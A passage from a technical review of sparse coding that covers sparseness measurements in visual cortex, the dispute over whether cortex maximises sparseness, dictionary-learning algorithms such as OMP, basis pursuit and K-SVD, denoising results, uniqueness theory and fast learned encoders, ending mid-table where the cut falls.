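A more direct test is to record from cells while an animal looks at natural scenes. Sparseness in these recordings can be measured in two ways. Lifetime sparseness describes one cell over many images, and is high if the cell responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Population sparseness describes many cells during one image, and is high if a few cells do most of the firing. Suppose one of four cells responds equally to every image and the other three never respond. Population sparseness is then as high as possible for every image, but the active cell's lifetime sparseness is zero. Lifetime sparseness averaged over cells matches population sparseness averaged over images when the cells are statistically independent, but cortical cells are not independent.

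Physiologists often use a score that Treves and Rolls introduced and Vinje and Gallant later refined. For N firing rates r₁ to r_N, it is

[1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N)

Lifetime sparseness uses the rates of one cell across N images, while population sparseness uses the rates of N cells during one image. The score runs from 0 to 1, as these examples with N = 4 show.

| Firing rates | Score |
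|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.57 |

Doubling every rate leaves the score unchanged, but adding the same amount to every rate lowers it. The last row adds one spike to every rate in the third row, and its score is only slightly more than half the third row's. Background firing can therefore make a very selective cell look much less sparse.

Recordings from the visual cortex have mostly given high sparseness scores. In the best-known study, published in *Science* in 2000, Vinje and Gallant used awake animals, whereas most other early studies used anaesthetised ones. Such experiments have also found that responses to natural images become sparser and less correlated when the image covers more of the visual field, which Zylberberg and colleagues attribute to inhibition within the cortex. This effect would be expected if cells compete to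 account for the image. More recently, de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute imaged the visual cortex of behaving mice as they viewed natural scenes and films. Graham quotes their survey as finding highly sparse responses in every area and layer and for every stimulus.

Graham also argues that spikes use so much energy that a brain could keep only a small fraction of its neurons active at once. The argument is sound, but it applies to any code a brain might use, so it gives no reason to think that the cortex represents each image with the sparsest available code, as the 1996 model does.

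Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, argue that high sparseness scores are hard to interpret because there is no reference value to compare them with. A cell that responds only to vertical edges of one size at one place will be silent most of the time, even if nothing in the cortex acts to reduce activity. Other experimenters have reported dense activity in visual cortex, and there is no agreed boundary between dense and sparse.

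Olshausen and Field had a random baseline for their model because they could compare its codes with those from random atoms. Physiologists can't do the same with an animal, because they can't replace its receptive fields with random ones. Decades later, researchers needed the same kind of baseline for sparse autoencoders, where it is easy to obtain.

### Whether the cortex maximises sparseness

Berkes and colleagues had no reference value for sparseness, so in 2009 they compared sparseness under different conditions. If the visual cortex learns a sparse code, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. If cells reach a sparse code by competing, disrupting the competition should make activity less sparse.

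They checked both expectations on a sparse coding model with 48 units, trained on small patches of natural images. As the model learned, its activity did become sparser. To explain the role of competition, they used a case with one input and two units, where the input is y = x₁ + 1.3x₂ plus noise. If y is 2, the sparse explanations are x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1.54. The units settle on one of these only because each inhibits the other. If the connections between them are weak, each accounts for the input separately, and both become active. Weakening these connections in the full model lowered every measure of sparseness.

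The first set of recordings came from 15 ferrets, aged from 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days, when they are adults. Each animal watched scenes from a film for 25 minutes in total while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. The second set came from three adult rats, first awake and then under four levels of the anaesthetic isoflurane, as they watched a film shot from the head of someone walking in the woods. Earlier work suggests that light isoflurane anaesthesia leaves the input to the cortex mostly intact but disrupts signals within the cortex and from higher areas. Light anaesthesia should therefore have a similar effect to weakening the connections in the model.

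Besides the lifetime and population scores, Berkes and colleagues computed activity sparseness, the fraction of units below a threshold at a given moment. In both species, all three measures changed in the direction opposite to what sparse coding predicts. The ferret column gives the rank correlation between sparseness and age, where −1 would mean that sparseness fell with every increase in age.

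| Measure | Model during learning | Ferrets, correlation with age | Model with weaker connections | Rats under deeper anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sparseness | Rises | −0.65 | Falls | Rises |
| Population sparseness | Rises | −0.75 | Falls | Rises |
| Activity sparseness | Rises | −0.79 | Falls | Rises |

Activity at different electrodes also became more interdependent as the ferrets grew up, with a correlation of 0.73 between dependence and age. This does not fit well with Barlow's idea that sensory codes reduce redundancy. Berkes and colleagues concluded that the high sparseness in earlier reports was probably a by-product of selective cells or an overestimate due to anaesthesia.

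Each electrode picked up several cells, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. Berkes and colleagues replied that this affects absolute values but not comparisons, which is reasonable as long as the number of cells per electrode does not change with age. The anaesthesia result is also hard to interpret because isoflurane suppressed background activity, and removing a constant background raises the score by itself, as the example of the rates 5, 1, 1, 1 shows. But activity sparseness, which such a shift should not affect, rose too. A result from three animals still needs replication.

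Zylberberg and DeWeese answered the ferret result in 2013 by showing that a sparse coding model can grow less sparse as it learns. They trained SAILnet twice with the same learning rates, target firing rate and photographs, and summed the activity of groups of eight units to imitate the ferret electrodes. In one run, the units began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so the network was almost silent at first and all three measures of sparseness fell during training. In the other, the units began with low thresholds and weak inhibition, and the measures rose. Both runs ended at similar levels of sparseness, with receptive fields that matched the macaque data equally well.

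The same thing happens in the original model. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran Olshausen and Field's published code and changed only the initial size of the atoms. Sparseness rose during learning when the random atoms began large and fell when they began small. A small atom needs a large weight to contribute much to the reconstruction, and the penalty discourages large weights. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.2, for example, a full-length atom whose overlap with the image is 1.2 will be active if no other atom competes with it. At a tenth of that length, the overlap is 0.12, which is below λ, so the unit stays inactive. As the atoms grow towards their final length, more units become active and sparseness falls.

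A sparse coding model's parameters set the level of sparseness at which it settles, and its starting point determines whether sparseness rises or falls to that level. The fall in sparseness in the ferrets therefore does not refute sparse coding, but a rise would not have been evidence for it either. To test sparse coding with the developmental data, we would need to know whether inhibition and firing thresholds are high enough when the eyes first open to make activity sparser than in the adult cortex.

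Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the differences between awake and anaesthetised cortex in the rat data may be a further challenge for sparse coding models, which their simulations do not address. They also accept that the growing dependence between cells counts against the usual efficiency arguments, including those behind SAILnet.

### Predicting responses

Everything so far concerns summaries of cells or their activity, but a complete theory of V1 would predict how each cell responds to a new image. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field estimated that roughly 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. They combined the fraction of V1 cells that experimenters had characterised with the fraction of those cells' responses that models could account for. They also pointed out that electrodes favour large and active cells. If most V1 cells fire rarely,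 as sparse coding suggests, standard methods would miss many of the cells the theory describes.

Deep networks have since become strong competitors on this test. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena et al., 2019) used two kinds of network, one fitted directly to the recordings and one already trained to classify photographs. Both predicted the responses better than older models based on Gabor-like filters. However, predicting responses is different from explaining why cells have the properties they do. The first kind of network learns its filters from the cells it has to predict. The second learns them from labelled photographs, but still needs recordings to determine how its units combine to predict each cell. Sparse coding attempts the harder task of deriving receptive fields from photographs alone, without labels or recordings,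 to explain why cells have them.

### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that V1 responses to natural scenes are often sparse, and the scores that Berkes and colleagues obtained were consistent with the high values in earlier studies. The two sides disagree about whether the cortex optimizes for sparseness.

Graham defends sparse coding, though he makes a weaker claim than the one Berkes and colleagues tested. He argues that natural environments have sparse structure, so any system that learns to represent them efficiently will become sparse. Brains also have other goals and need not reach the optimum, which answers the objection that a brain minimising activity would do best to be dead. He thinks the main criticism is that the retina and the thalamus, which process visual signals before V1, lack Gabor-like cells. He replies that retinal filters still give sparser responses than other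 filters that decorrelate the image equally well.

The weaker claim fits the evidence better but is much harder to test, because one can attribute any shortfall in sparseness to the brain's other goals. Graham does not discuss the ferret or rat recordings.

Berkes and colleagues suggest that V1 combines incoming signals with feedback from higher areas, which use the overall interpretation of a scene to resolve ambiguous details. Such feedback would make cells depend on one another and could make activity denser during wakefulness. Zylberberg and DeWeese grant that such a theory may be better in some respects, but they objected in 2013 that it had not yet explained the shapes of simple cells' receptive fields, as sparse coding had. Sparse coding still had no clear account of complex cells.

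Measuring the connections between cells might distinguish between the theories better than further measurements of sparseness. SAILnet predicts that V1 cells with similar receptive fields strongly inhibit each other, and that the strengths of inhibition follow a roughly lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. Zylberberg and colleagues warn that these strengths are difficult to measure, because inhibition between two excitatory cells passes through at least one other cell.

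## Dictionaries in signal processing, 1993 to 2015

Engineers used sparse codes to compress, repair or clean signals, regardless of whether the cortex did anything similar. Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from photographs, whereas most signal processing in the early 1990s used hand-designed dictionaries, such as sets of cosine waves or wavelets (short waves at many positions and scales). The first problem was therefore how to find a good code with a fixed dictionary.

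### Finding a code

Mallat and Zhang published matching pursuit in 1993. It builds a code one atom at a time, starting with an empty code and the whole signal as the remainder. At each step it computes the overlap between the remainder and every atom, and picks the atom with the largest overlap in absolute value. It adds that overlap to the atom's weight and subtracts the atom's contribution from the remainder. It stops when the remainder is small enough or the code has reached its permitted size.

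For the signal (1.6, 1.2) and the three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the algorithm first picks the diagonal atom, which has the largest overlap, 1.92. This leaves a remainder of (0.448, −0.336). The algorithm then gives the horizontal atom a weight of 0.448 and the vertical atom a weight of −0.336, which reduces the remainder to zero. The code is exact, but it uses all three atoms when two would be enough. This is because the diagonal atom's weight was chosen as the best for that atom alone, and the algorithm never corrected it after adding the others.

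Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which several groups developed at about the same time, fixes this by refitting the weights of all the chosen atoms each time it adds a new one. Once it has picked the diagonal and horizontal atoms, the refit gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.7, which reproduce the signal exactly. After each refit, the remainder is at right angles to all the atoms already chosen, so OMP never picks the same atom twice.

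Both methods are greedy. At each step they add the atom that overlaps most with what remains of the signal, and they never discard one, so an early mistake can be permanent. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the signal (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two. The third atom's overlap with the signal is 4/3, against 1 for each of the true atoms, so OMP takes the third atom first. If it can use only two atoms, it ends with the wrong pair.

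Basis pursuit, which Chen, Donoho and Saunders introduced later in the 1990s, chooses all the weights together. It finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce the signal exactly. If we write each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers, the norm and the constraints are both linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. For (1.6, 1.2), basis pursuit returns the same weights as OMP, 0.7 and 1.5, and in the three-dimensional example it finds the correct pair.

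For noisy signals, basis pursuit allows some error and minimizes the usual sum of squared error and an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks the weights. In the earlier example of a dictionary update, with λ = 0.2, it shrinks 0.7 and 1.5 to 0.575 and 1.375. Greedy methods avoid this shrinkage and are usually faster and much easier to program. Some sparse autoencoders later used matching pursuit in the encoder.

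### K-SVD

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, approached the learning of a dictionary as an extension of clustering. The standard clustering algorithm, K-means, assigns each data item to the nearest of K prototypes, then moves each prototype to the average of its items, and repeats. This is an extreme kind of sparse coding, in which each item uses one atom and the weight is always 1. K-SVD lets an item use several atoms with any weights. Each round has two stages:

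1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find a code for every item, usually with OMP and a limit on the number of atoms.
2. Go through the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take only the items that use it, and subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from them. Then find the one pattern, with one weight per item, that best fits what is left. This pattern becomes the new atom, and the weights replace the old ones.

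The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factoring a table of numbers, solves the fitting problem in the second stage exactly. The fit must include only items that already use the atom, because otherwise it would give nearly every item a non-zero weight and the code would no longer be sparse.

Suppose two items use the atom (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2). With the best weights for this atom, 2.0 and 2.2, the total squared error is 1.16. K-SVD replaces the atom with (0.71, 0.71) and gives both items a weight of 2.12, which reduces the error to 1.00, the minimum possible with a single atom.

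The 1996 rule would instead have turned the atom slightly in a helpful direction. Engan and colleagues' method of optimal directions had already improved on this by computing the best dictionary for fixed codes all at once. Aharon and colleagues point out that the 1996 rule would reach the same dictionary if it took enough small steps with the codes held fixed. Unlike both methods, K-SVD changes each atom together with its weights, so it updates the next atom using improved weights. When Aharon and colleagues tried updating all the atoms in parallel, the results were worse and typically took more than four times as many rounds.

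If the first stage found the best codes, the error could never rise, and K-SVD would converge, though not necessarily to the best dictionary. OMP doesn't always find the best codes, so convergence isn't guaranteed, but K-SVD converged in all of the paper's experiments. The algorithm also replaces any atom that few items use, and one of any two atoms that have become nearly identical, with the item that the dictionary currently represents worst.

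### How Aharon and colleagues tested the dictionary

Aharon and colleagues first tested recovery on artificial data. They drew 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 signals, each a combination of three atoms, with varying amounts of added noise. They counted a true atom as found if its overlap with the nearest learned atom was above 0.99, which allows an angle of about 8 degrees between them. They compared their algorithm with two other learning algorithms, the method of optimal directions and one that also assumes a prior distribution for the dictionary. This test of recovery was stricter than the one in the 1996 paper.

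Photographs have no known atoms to find, so Aharon and colleagues compared their learned dictionary with designed ones. They trained 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from pictures of faces. The two designed dictionaries were the same size, one made of step-shaped Haar functions and the other of cosine waves from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format also uses. The researchers deleted between 20% and 90% of the pixels from a face that was not in the training set, then used each dictionary to restore it. OMP found a code for the surviving pixels of each patch, and the atoms in the code filled the gaps. The learned dictionary gave the smallest errors.

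In a compression test on the same face, the learned dictionary gained up to 1 or 2 decibels over the others at rates below 1.5 bits per pixel. The comparison somewhat favored the learned dictionary because it had been trained on faces, while the others were designed for images in general. The bit count also covered only the codes, although a receiver would need the dictionary too. Aharon and colleagues called these results preliminary and said the tests were meant only to prove the concept.

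### Removing noise

Denoising was a harder test because it had strong competitors and an agreed set of experiments. An experimenter takes a clean image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and asks an algorithm to recover the original. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Brightness in an ordinary image file goes up to 255. Noise with σ = 25 gives the untreated image a PSNR of 20.17 dB. Each further decibel means a mean squared error about 21% smaller.

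Sparse coding removes noise because a few atoms can represent an edge or a texture but not random noise. *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries* (Elad and Aharon, 2006) uses 256 atoms for patches of 8 × 8 pixels. For each patch, OMP adds atoms until the average error per pixel falls to 1.15σ, slightly above the noise's standard deviation σ, and the method treats the remainder as noise. A patch needs about three atoms on average at σ = 10 and barely more than one at σ = 20.

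The patches overlap, so most pixels belong to 64 of them. The final value of such a pixel is a weighted average of its 64 estimates and its original noisy value, which has a weight of 30/σ. At σ = 25 that weight is 1.2, so the noisy value contributes less than 2% of the result.

Elad and Aharon compared three dictionaries. One was a fixed set of cosine waves. K-SVD learned the second from 100,000 patches of other, clean photographs, and the third from the noisy image itself, alternating ten times between coding the patches and updating the atoms. The outside competitor was a method that Portilla and colleagues had published in 2003, based on a statistical model of wavelet coefficients. These are the averages over the standard test images for noise levels below σ = 50:

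| Method | Average PSNR |
|---|---|
| Fixed cosine dictionary | 34.45 dB |
| Dictionary learned from other photographs | About the same as the cosine dictionary |
| Portilla and colleagues | 34.62 dB |
| Dictionary learned from the noisy image | 34.86 dB |

In the second row, a dictionary learned from natural photographs, much like those of the neuroscientists, did no better than a fixed dictionary of cosine waves. Fitting the dictionary to the particular image improved the results, most of all when the image had a distinctive texture, as in "Barbara", a test photograph with areas of fine detail. Extra atoms helped very little. On one image, going from 64 atoms to 512 raised the score by at most 0.16 dB.

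The advantage over Portilla and colleagues was 0.24 dB, or about 5% less squared error, but it varied across images. *Image Denoising Via Learned Dictionaries and Sparse representation*, a conference paper by Elad and Aharon on the same method, gives the scores for each image.

| Image | Portilla and colleagues, σ = 25 | Learned, σ = 25 | Portilla and colleagues, σ = 100 | Learned, σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
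| House | 31.40 | 32.15 | 25.11 | 23.71 |
| Peppers | 29.21 | 29.73 | 22.66 | 21.75 |
| Barbara | 29.13 | 29.60 | 22.61 | 21.89 |
| Boats | 29.37 | 29.28 | 23.75 | 22.81 |
| Fingerprint | 27.45 | 27.26 | 21.22 | 18.30 |
| Lena | 31.69 | 31.32 | 25.64 | 24.46 |

At σ = 25 the learned dictionary did better on three of the six images, and at σ = 100 it did worse on all six. Elad and Aharon caution that results at high noise are hard to interpret, because brightness values must stay between 0 and 255 and clipping them makes the noise non-Gaussian. But both methods were tested under the same conditions, and the learned dictionary's results deteriorated faster. It also processed only 8 × 8 pixels at a time, while wavelet methods can use structure at larger scales.

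### What replaced learned dictionaries

According to the conference paper, non-local means, a method by Buades and colleagues, was already slightly better but much slower. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. It uses no dictionary and relies instead on repetition within images. A picture of a brick wall, for instance, contains many noisy copies of the same pattern.

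In 2007 Dabov and colleagues developed this idea into BM3D, which gathers similar patches from different parts of an image into a stack and filters the whole stack at once with fixed transforms. BM3D became the standard baseline for later methods. In 2009 Mairal and colleagues combined this grouping of patches with learned dictionaries by making similar patches use the same atoms.

Burger, Schuler and Harmeling reported in 2012 that a plain neural network trained on a large collection of images could compete with BM3D. By 2017 the convolutional network DnCNN, by Zhang and colleagues, had clearly overtaken BM3D on the usual benchmarks. These deep networks learn to remove noise by training on many pairs of noisy and clean images, without an explicit dictionary or a sparsity penalty.

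Denoising researchers had adopted learned dictionaries because they improved results by a fraction of a decibel, and they moved on when other methods improved results more. This did not refute the sparse model of images, because denoising scores did not measure whether the atoms were the true components of an image. Mathematicians divided that question into two parts. They asked when the code is unique if the dictionary is known, and when the data determine the dictionary itself.

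### When a code is unique

The answer to the first question depends on how much the atoms overlap. The coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between any two different atoms. It is 0 when all the atoms are at right angles, and 1 when two of them point along the same line. Donoho and Elad, Gribonval and Nielsen, and Tropp proved versions of the following result in 2003 and 2004. If a signal has an exact code with fewer than

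½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero weights, then no other code for that signal is as sparse, and both basis pursuit and OMP will find it.

The proof for OMP is short. Suppose the signal is a combination of k atoms and the largest weight has size w. The atom with that weight has an overlap of at least w − (k − 1)μw with the signal, since each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μw. An atom outside the combination has an overlap of at most kμw. OMP is therefore certain to choose one of the k atoms in the combination if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

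After the refit, the remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument also applies at the next step. OMP never repeats an atom, so it finds all k in at most k steps. The code must also be unique. If two codes were both below the limit, OMP would have to return both from the same signal and dictionary, which is impossible.

In the three-atom dictionary, the closest pair is (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.8. The limit is ½(1 + 1.25) = 1.125, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom. This agrees with the earlier example, where (1.2, 1.6) had a two-atom code but also a sparser one.

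Now take a size closer to that of a language model, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions. So many atoms can't all be at right angles to one another. For p atoms in m dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that is possible:

μ ≥ √((p − m) / (m(p − 1)))

With p = 4,096 atoms in m = 512 dimensions, the bound puts the largest overlap between two atoms at about 0.041 or more. The number of active atoms must then be below ½(1 + 1/0.0413), or about 12.6, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active atoms for any dictionary of this size. If the atoms are random directions, the closest pair has an overlap of roughly 0.23, and the guarantee covers only two active atoms. If any two atoms in a dictionary overlap by a third or more, it covers at most one.

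### Why practice does better

These limits are low because they allow for the worst case. Coherence depends only on the closest pair of atoms, and the proof treats every pair as equally close. The proof also assumes that interference from the active atoms all adds up in the same direction.

Neither assumption is typical. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually overlap by about 1/√512, or 0.044, and the overlaps are as often negative as positive. Suppose 20 random atoms are active with equal weights. In the worst case the proof allows, their combined overlap with an inactive atom is 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 times one weight. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the total is usually about √20 × 0.044, or 0.2 times one weight.

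Uniqueness alone also holds far beyond the coherence limit. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination with non-zero weights sums to zero. If two different codes with k atoms each gave the same signal, their difference would be such a combination of at most 2k atoms. Codes with fewer than half as many atoms as the spark are therefore unique. Any 512 random directions in 512 dimensions are almost certain to be independent, so a random dictionary has a spark of 513, and codes with up to 256 atoms are unique. However, no known fast method is guaranteed to find them at that density.

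Compressed sensing, a theory from the mid-2000s about recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, gives a more realistic estimate of what fast methods can do. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, summarise its main condition. If a known dictionary has p atoms in m dimensions and behaves like a random one, accurate recovery of a code with k non-zero weights is possible when

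m ≥ Ck log(p/k)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the sizes. If C were 2, for instance, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions could have codes with 60 active atoms, where coherence guaranteed two.

The estimate applies to dictionaries that behave like random ones, and learned dictionaries often don't. An image dictionary may contain the same edge at two positions one pixel apart, and these atoms overlap heavily. If an algorithm selects the wrong one, the code is wrong even though the reconstructed image hardly changes.

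### When the data determine the dictionary

In the second problem, both the dictionary and the codes are unknown. The data stay the same if we reorder the atoms, or change an atom's length or sign, and adjust the codes to match. We can therefore recover the dictionary and codes only up to the order and scale of the atoms, or up to order and sign if all atoms have unit length.

Within those limits, a geometric argument shows how data can determine a dictionary. Suppose every item combines exactly two atoms in a space of many dimensions. Items that use atoms 1 and 2 lie on one plane, and items that use atoms 1 and 3 lie on another. The planes meet along a line in the direction of atom 1. If every plane contains enough items to identify it, the intersections give the directions of all the atoms. For items with k atoms, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, one for each set of k atoms.

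Any k items span a subspace of at most k dimensions, whether or not they share the same atoms, so it takes one more item in the same subspace to show that the shared subspace is not an accident. This suggests that each set of k atoms needs k + 1 items. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved that this number is enough under several assumptions. Each item must use exactly k atoms, every possible set of k atoms must occur at least k + 1 times, and the items must not line up in special ways that make two sets look alike. The true dictionary must also give unique codes for k atoms, and any rival dictionary and its codes must meet similar conditions.

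Hillar and Sommer removed the need to assume that a rival dictionary gives unique codes, since an algorithm might return one that does not. They assume that the true dictionary gives unique codes for k atoms, and that the rival has the same number of atoms and reproduces all the data exactly with at most k atoms per item. If the weights are random and each set of k atoms occurs k + 1 times, the rival must be the true dictionary, up to order and scale, with probability one. They also describe a fixed collection of codes that guarantees this result for every such true dictionary, but it needs far more data.

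Both versions of the theorem require very large datasets. With 50 atoms and three active at a time, as in the artificial test of K-SVD, there are 19,600 possible sets of active atoms, so the random version requires 78,400 items and the fixed version more than a billion. Aharon and colleagues used 1,500 items in that test. With 4,096 atoms and 12 active at a time, the random version would require about 6 × 10³⁵ items. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments with moderate compression succeed with less data than their theorems require, and that nobody knew how far the bounds could be lowered.

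The requirement of exact reconstruction is at least as restrictive. Hillar and Sommer's result means that any algorithm that reconstructs such data perfectly, using at most k atoms, has found the true dictionary. This is consistent with the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders missed most of the true directions in artificial data, because the autoencoders' reconstructions were fairly good but far from exact. Hillar and Sommer left noisy data for future work, and also left open whether a learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an exact reconstruction.

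One of their examples shows that the appearance of a dictionary's atoms can be a poor guide to what its codes capture. A random matrix compresses each 16 × 16 patch of natural images to half as many numbers, and the atoms learned from the compressed data look like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches reveals the familiar edge-like Gabor patterns, which shows that the codes had captured the structure of the images.

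### A fast algorithm with a proof

Uniqueness theorems don't provide a way to find the dictionary. K-SVD and similar algorithms can get stuck at a poor solution, and for years nobody could prove that any fast algorithm would avoid this. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed to be the first such proof, for a simpler version of the problem. In this version, the dictionary has as many atoms as the data have dimensions, the atoms are linearly independent, and there is no noise. Each atom is active in each item independently, with the same small probability θ, and the size of its weight is random.

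Their method searches for one atom's record at a time, which is the list of that atom's weights across all the items. Because the dictionary is square and invertible, each record is a weighted combination of the rows of the data table. The records are the sparsest lists that such combinations can produce. With 10,000 items and θ = 0.05, for example, one atom's record has about 500 non-zero entries, while a mixture of two records has about 975, because the two atoms are seldom active in the same items.

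Searching directly for the sparsest combination would be too slow, so Spielman and colleagues again replace L0 with L1, which turns the search into a linear program. They rule out the list of all zeros with a constraint built from one data item or the sum of two. Solving the program tends to give the record of an atom that is prominent in the chosen items. They repeat this for many choices, keep the sparsest independent records, and calculate the atoms from them.

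Spielman and colleagues prove that for m-dimensional data their method works with high probability when up to about √m atoms are active per item and the number of items is at least of the order of m² log² m. For 512 dimensions, leaving out the constants, that is about 23 active atoms and 10 million items. Algorithms of this type fail at only slightly higher densities, around √(m log m) active atoms per item. In principle, on the order of m log m items are enough to determine the dictionary uniquely, even when a fixed fraction of all the atoms is active in each item. That number is close to the minimum, since every atom has to appear at least once.

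The proof does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries, because the records are no longer combinations of the data's rows when there are more atoms than dimensions. It also depends on atoms being active independently and equally often, but in photographs, neighbouring pieces of an edge tend to occur together, and some patterns are far more common than others.

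## Sparse features in machine learning, 2006 to 2014

Machine learning researchers gave classifiers the sparse codes of many small image patches instead of raw pixels, and judged a dictionary by how often the classifier then named the object correctly. Sparse codes looked promising because a simple linear boundary is more likely to separate categories when the data are spread over many dimensions. Researchers could also learn the dictionary from plentiful unlabelled photographs and use the scarce labelled ones to train the classifier.

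The main obstacle was speed, because a recognition system codes a patch at nearly every position in an image and each code requires its own search. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) describes this computation as a barrier to real-time use.

In 2006, Lee, Battle and colleagues introduced feature-sign search, a faster exact method for finding the best code, in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*. If we knew whether each weight in the best code was positive, negative or zero, the L1 penalty would become a signed sum of the weights, and a formula would give their values. Feature-sign search guesses the signs, solves the resulting problem and corrects the guess. Each step lowers the objective and there are finitely many sign patterns, so the method always reaches the best code.

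The feature-sign search algorithm coded 100 image patches with 512 atoms in 2.2 seconds, against 89 seconds for the solver that Chen, Donoho and Saunders used for basis pursuit. But at 0.02 seconds per patch, coding a patch around every pixel of a 128 × 128 image would still take about six minutes. In related work, sparse codes cut test errors by 11 to 36% on tasks including object recognition and text categorisation.

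### Training an encoder to predict the code

The alternative was to train a network, called an encoder, to predict the code. The search is then needed only during training, and each later item takes one pass through the encoder. Fast prediction of this kind is now called amortised inference, as in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026).

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained an encoder and a decoder together, with the decoder's columns as the atoms. For each image patch, their algorithm starts from the code the encoder predicts and adjusts it to reduce both the error in rebuilding the patch and the code's distance from the prediction. It then updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the same two quantities. After a few thousand patches, adjusting the code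 took only about four steps per patch.

Backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through the layers, was not enough to train the whole network. The function that made the codes sparse was almost flat for most inputs, so hardly any of the error signal reached the encoder.

Ranzato and colleagues used the learned encoder as the first layer of a larger network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's test error was 0.60%, compared with 0.70% when the first layer started with random weights, a difference of ten digits in the test set of 10,000. When they added distorted copies of the digits to the training set, using the learned encoder reduced the error from 0.49% to 0.39%. This was the lowest error reported at the time, although they noted that it was not statistically different from the previous record of 0.40%.

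Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, added an encoder to the usual sparse coding objective:

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + α‖a − F(x)‖²

Here F(x) is the encoder's prediction, and α sets how closely the code must follow it. With α at zero, this is ordinary sparse coding. As α approaches infinity, the code approaches the prediction, and the model becomes a sparse autoencoder. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set α to 1. They reported that the autoencoder version worked well when there were about as many atoms as input dimensions, but a finite α gave better features for highly overcomplete dictionaries.

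Their encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, but less accurate. The codes it predicted had a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1 decibels relative to the exact codes, so the squared error was about half the signal's power. The classifier still did slightly better with the predicted codes than with the exact ones on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories. On MNIST, the method had the best recognition accuracy of those compared, despite having the worst reconstruction error.

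One possible reason is that the encoder's output is more stable. When an image changes slightly, an exact solver may switch from one atom to a similar one, which gives the classifier a different input for nearly the same picture. In a test on video, the encoder's units changed sign between frames less often than the exact weights did. *Representation Learning* (2012) also notes that training with an encoder favours codes that a smooth function can compute.

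### What a single pass loses

A simple one-pass encoder computes each atom's overlap with the signal and keeps the atoms whose overlap exceeds a fixed threshold, so its selection can change with the signal's brightness. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the signal (1.2, 1.6) has overlaps of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and a threshold of 1.7 correctly selects only the third atom. At half the brightness, the signal is (0.6, 0.8), the overlaps are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and no atom passes. A threshold of 0.9 works for the dim signal but selects all three atoms for the bright one. An iterative solver with λ = 0.2 selects only the third atom in both cases, with weights of 1.8 for the bright signal and 0.8 for the dim one.

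The solver succeeds because the atoms compete, as they did in the 1996 network. Machine learning researchers call this "explaining away". The one-pass encoder can't do this because it computes each unit's activity independently.

But competition takes many steps. A standard solver, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), repeats the update

a ← h(Wx + Sa)

where W measures the overlaps between the atoms and the signal, S makes overlapping atoms inhibit one another, and h is soft thresholding. With λ = 0.2 and a step size of ½, the first step gives the three atoms weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It takes 46 steps to bring the horizontal and vertical weights to zero.

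Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept the form of the ISTA update but fixed the number of steps in advance. ISTA calculates W, S and the threshold from the dictionary. Their learned version, LISTA, trains them on patches paired with exact codes to make the result as accurate as possible after the fixed number of steps. LISTA can be more accurate than ISTA in the same number of steps because it only has to work on data like its training data. Moreau and Bruna (2016) likewise note that general solvers do not exploit the distribution of the inputs.

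The table gives the average squared error between predicted and exact codes for 10 × 10 patches. FISTA is a faster version of ISTA.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, encoder of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues | 8.6 | 10.7 |
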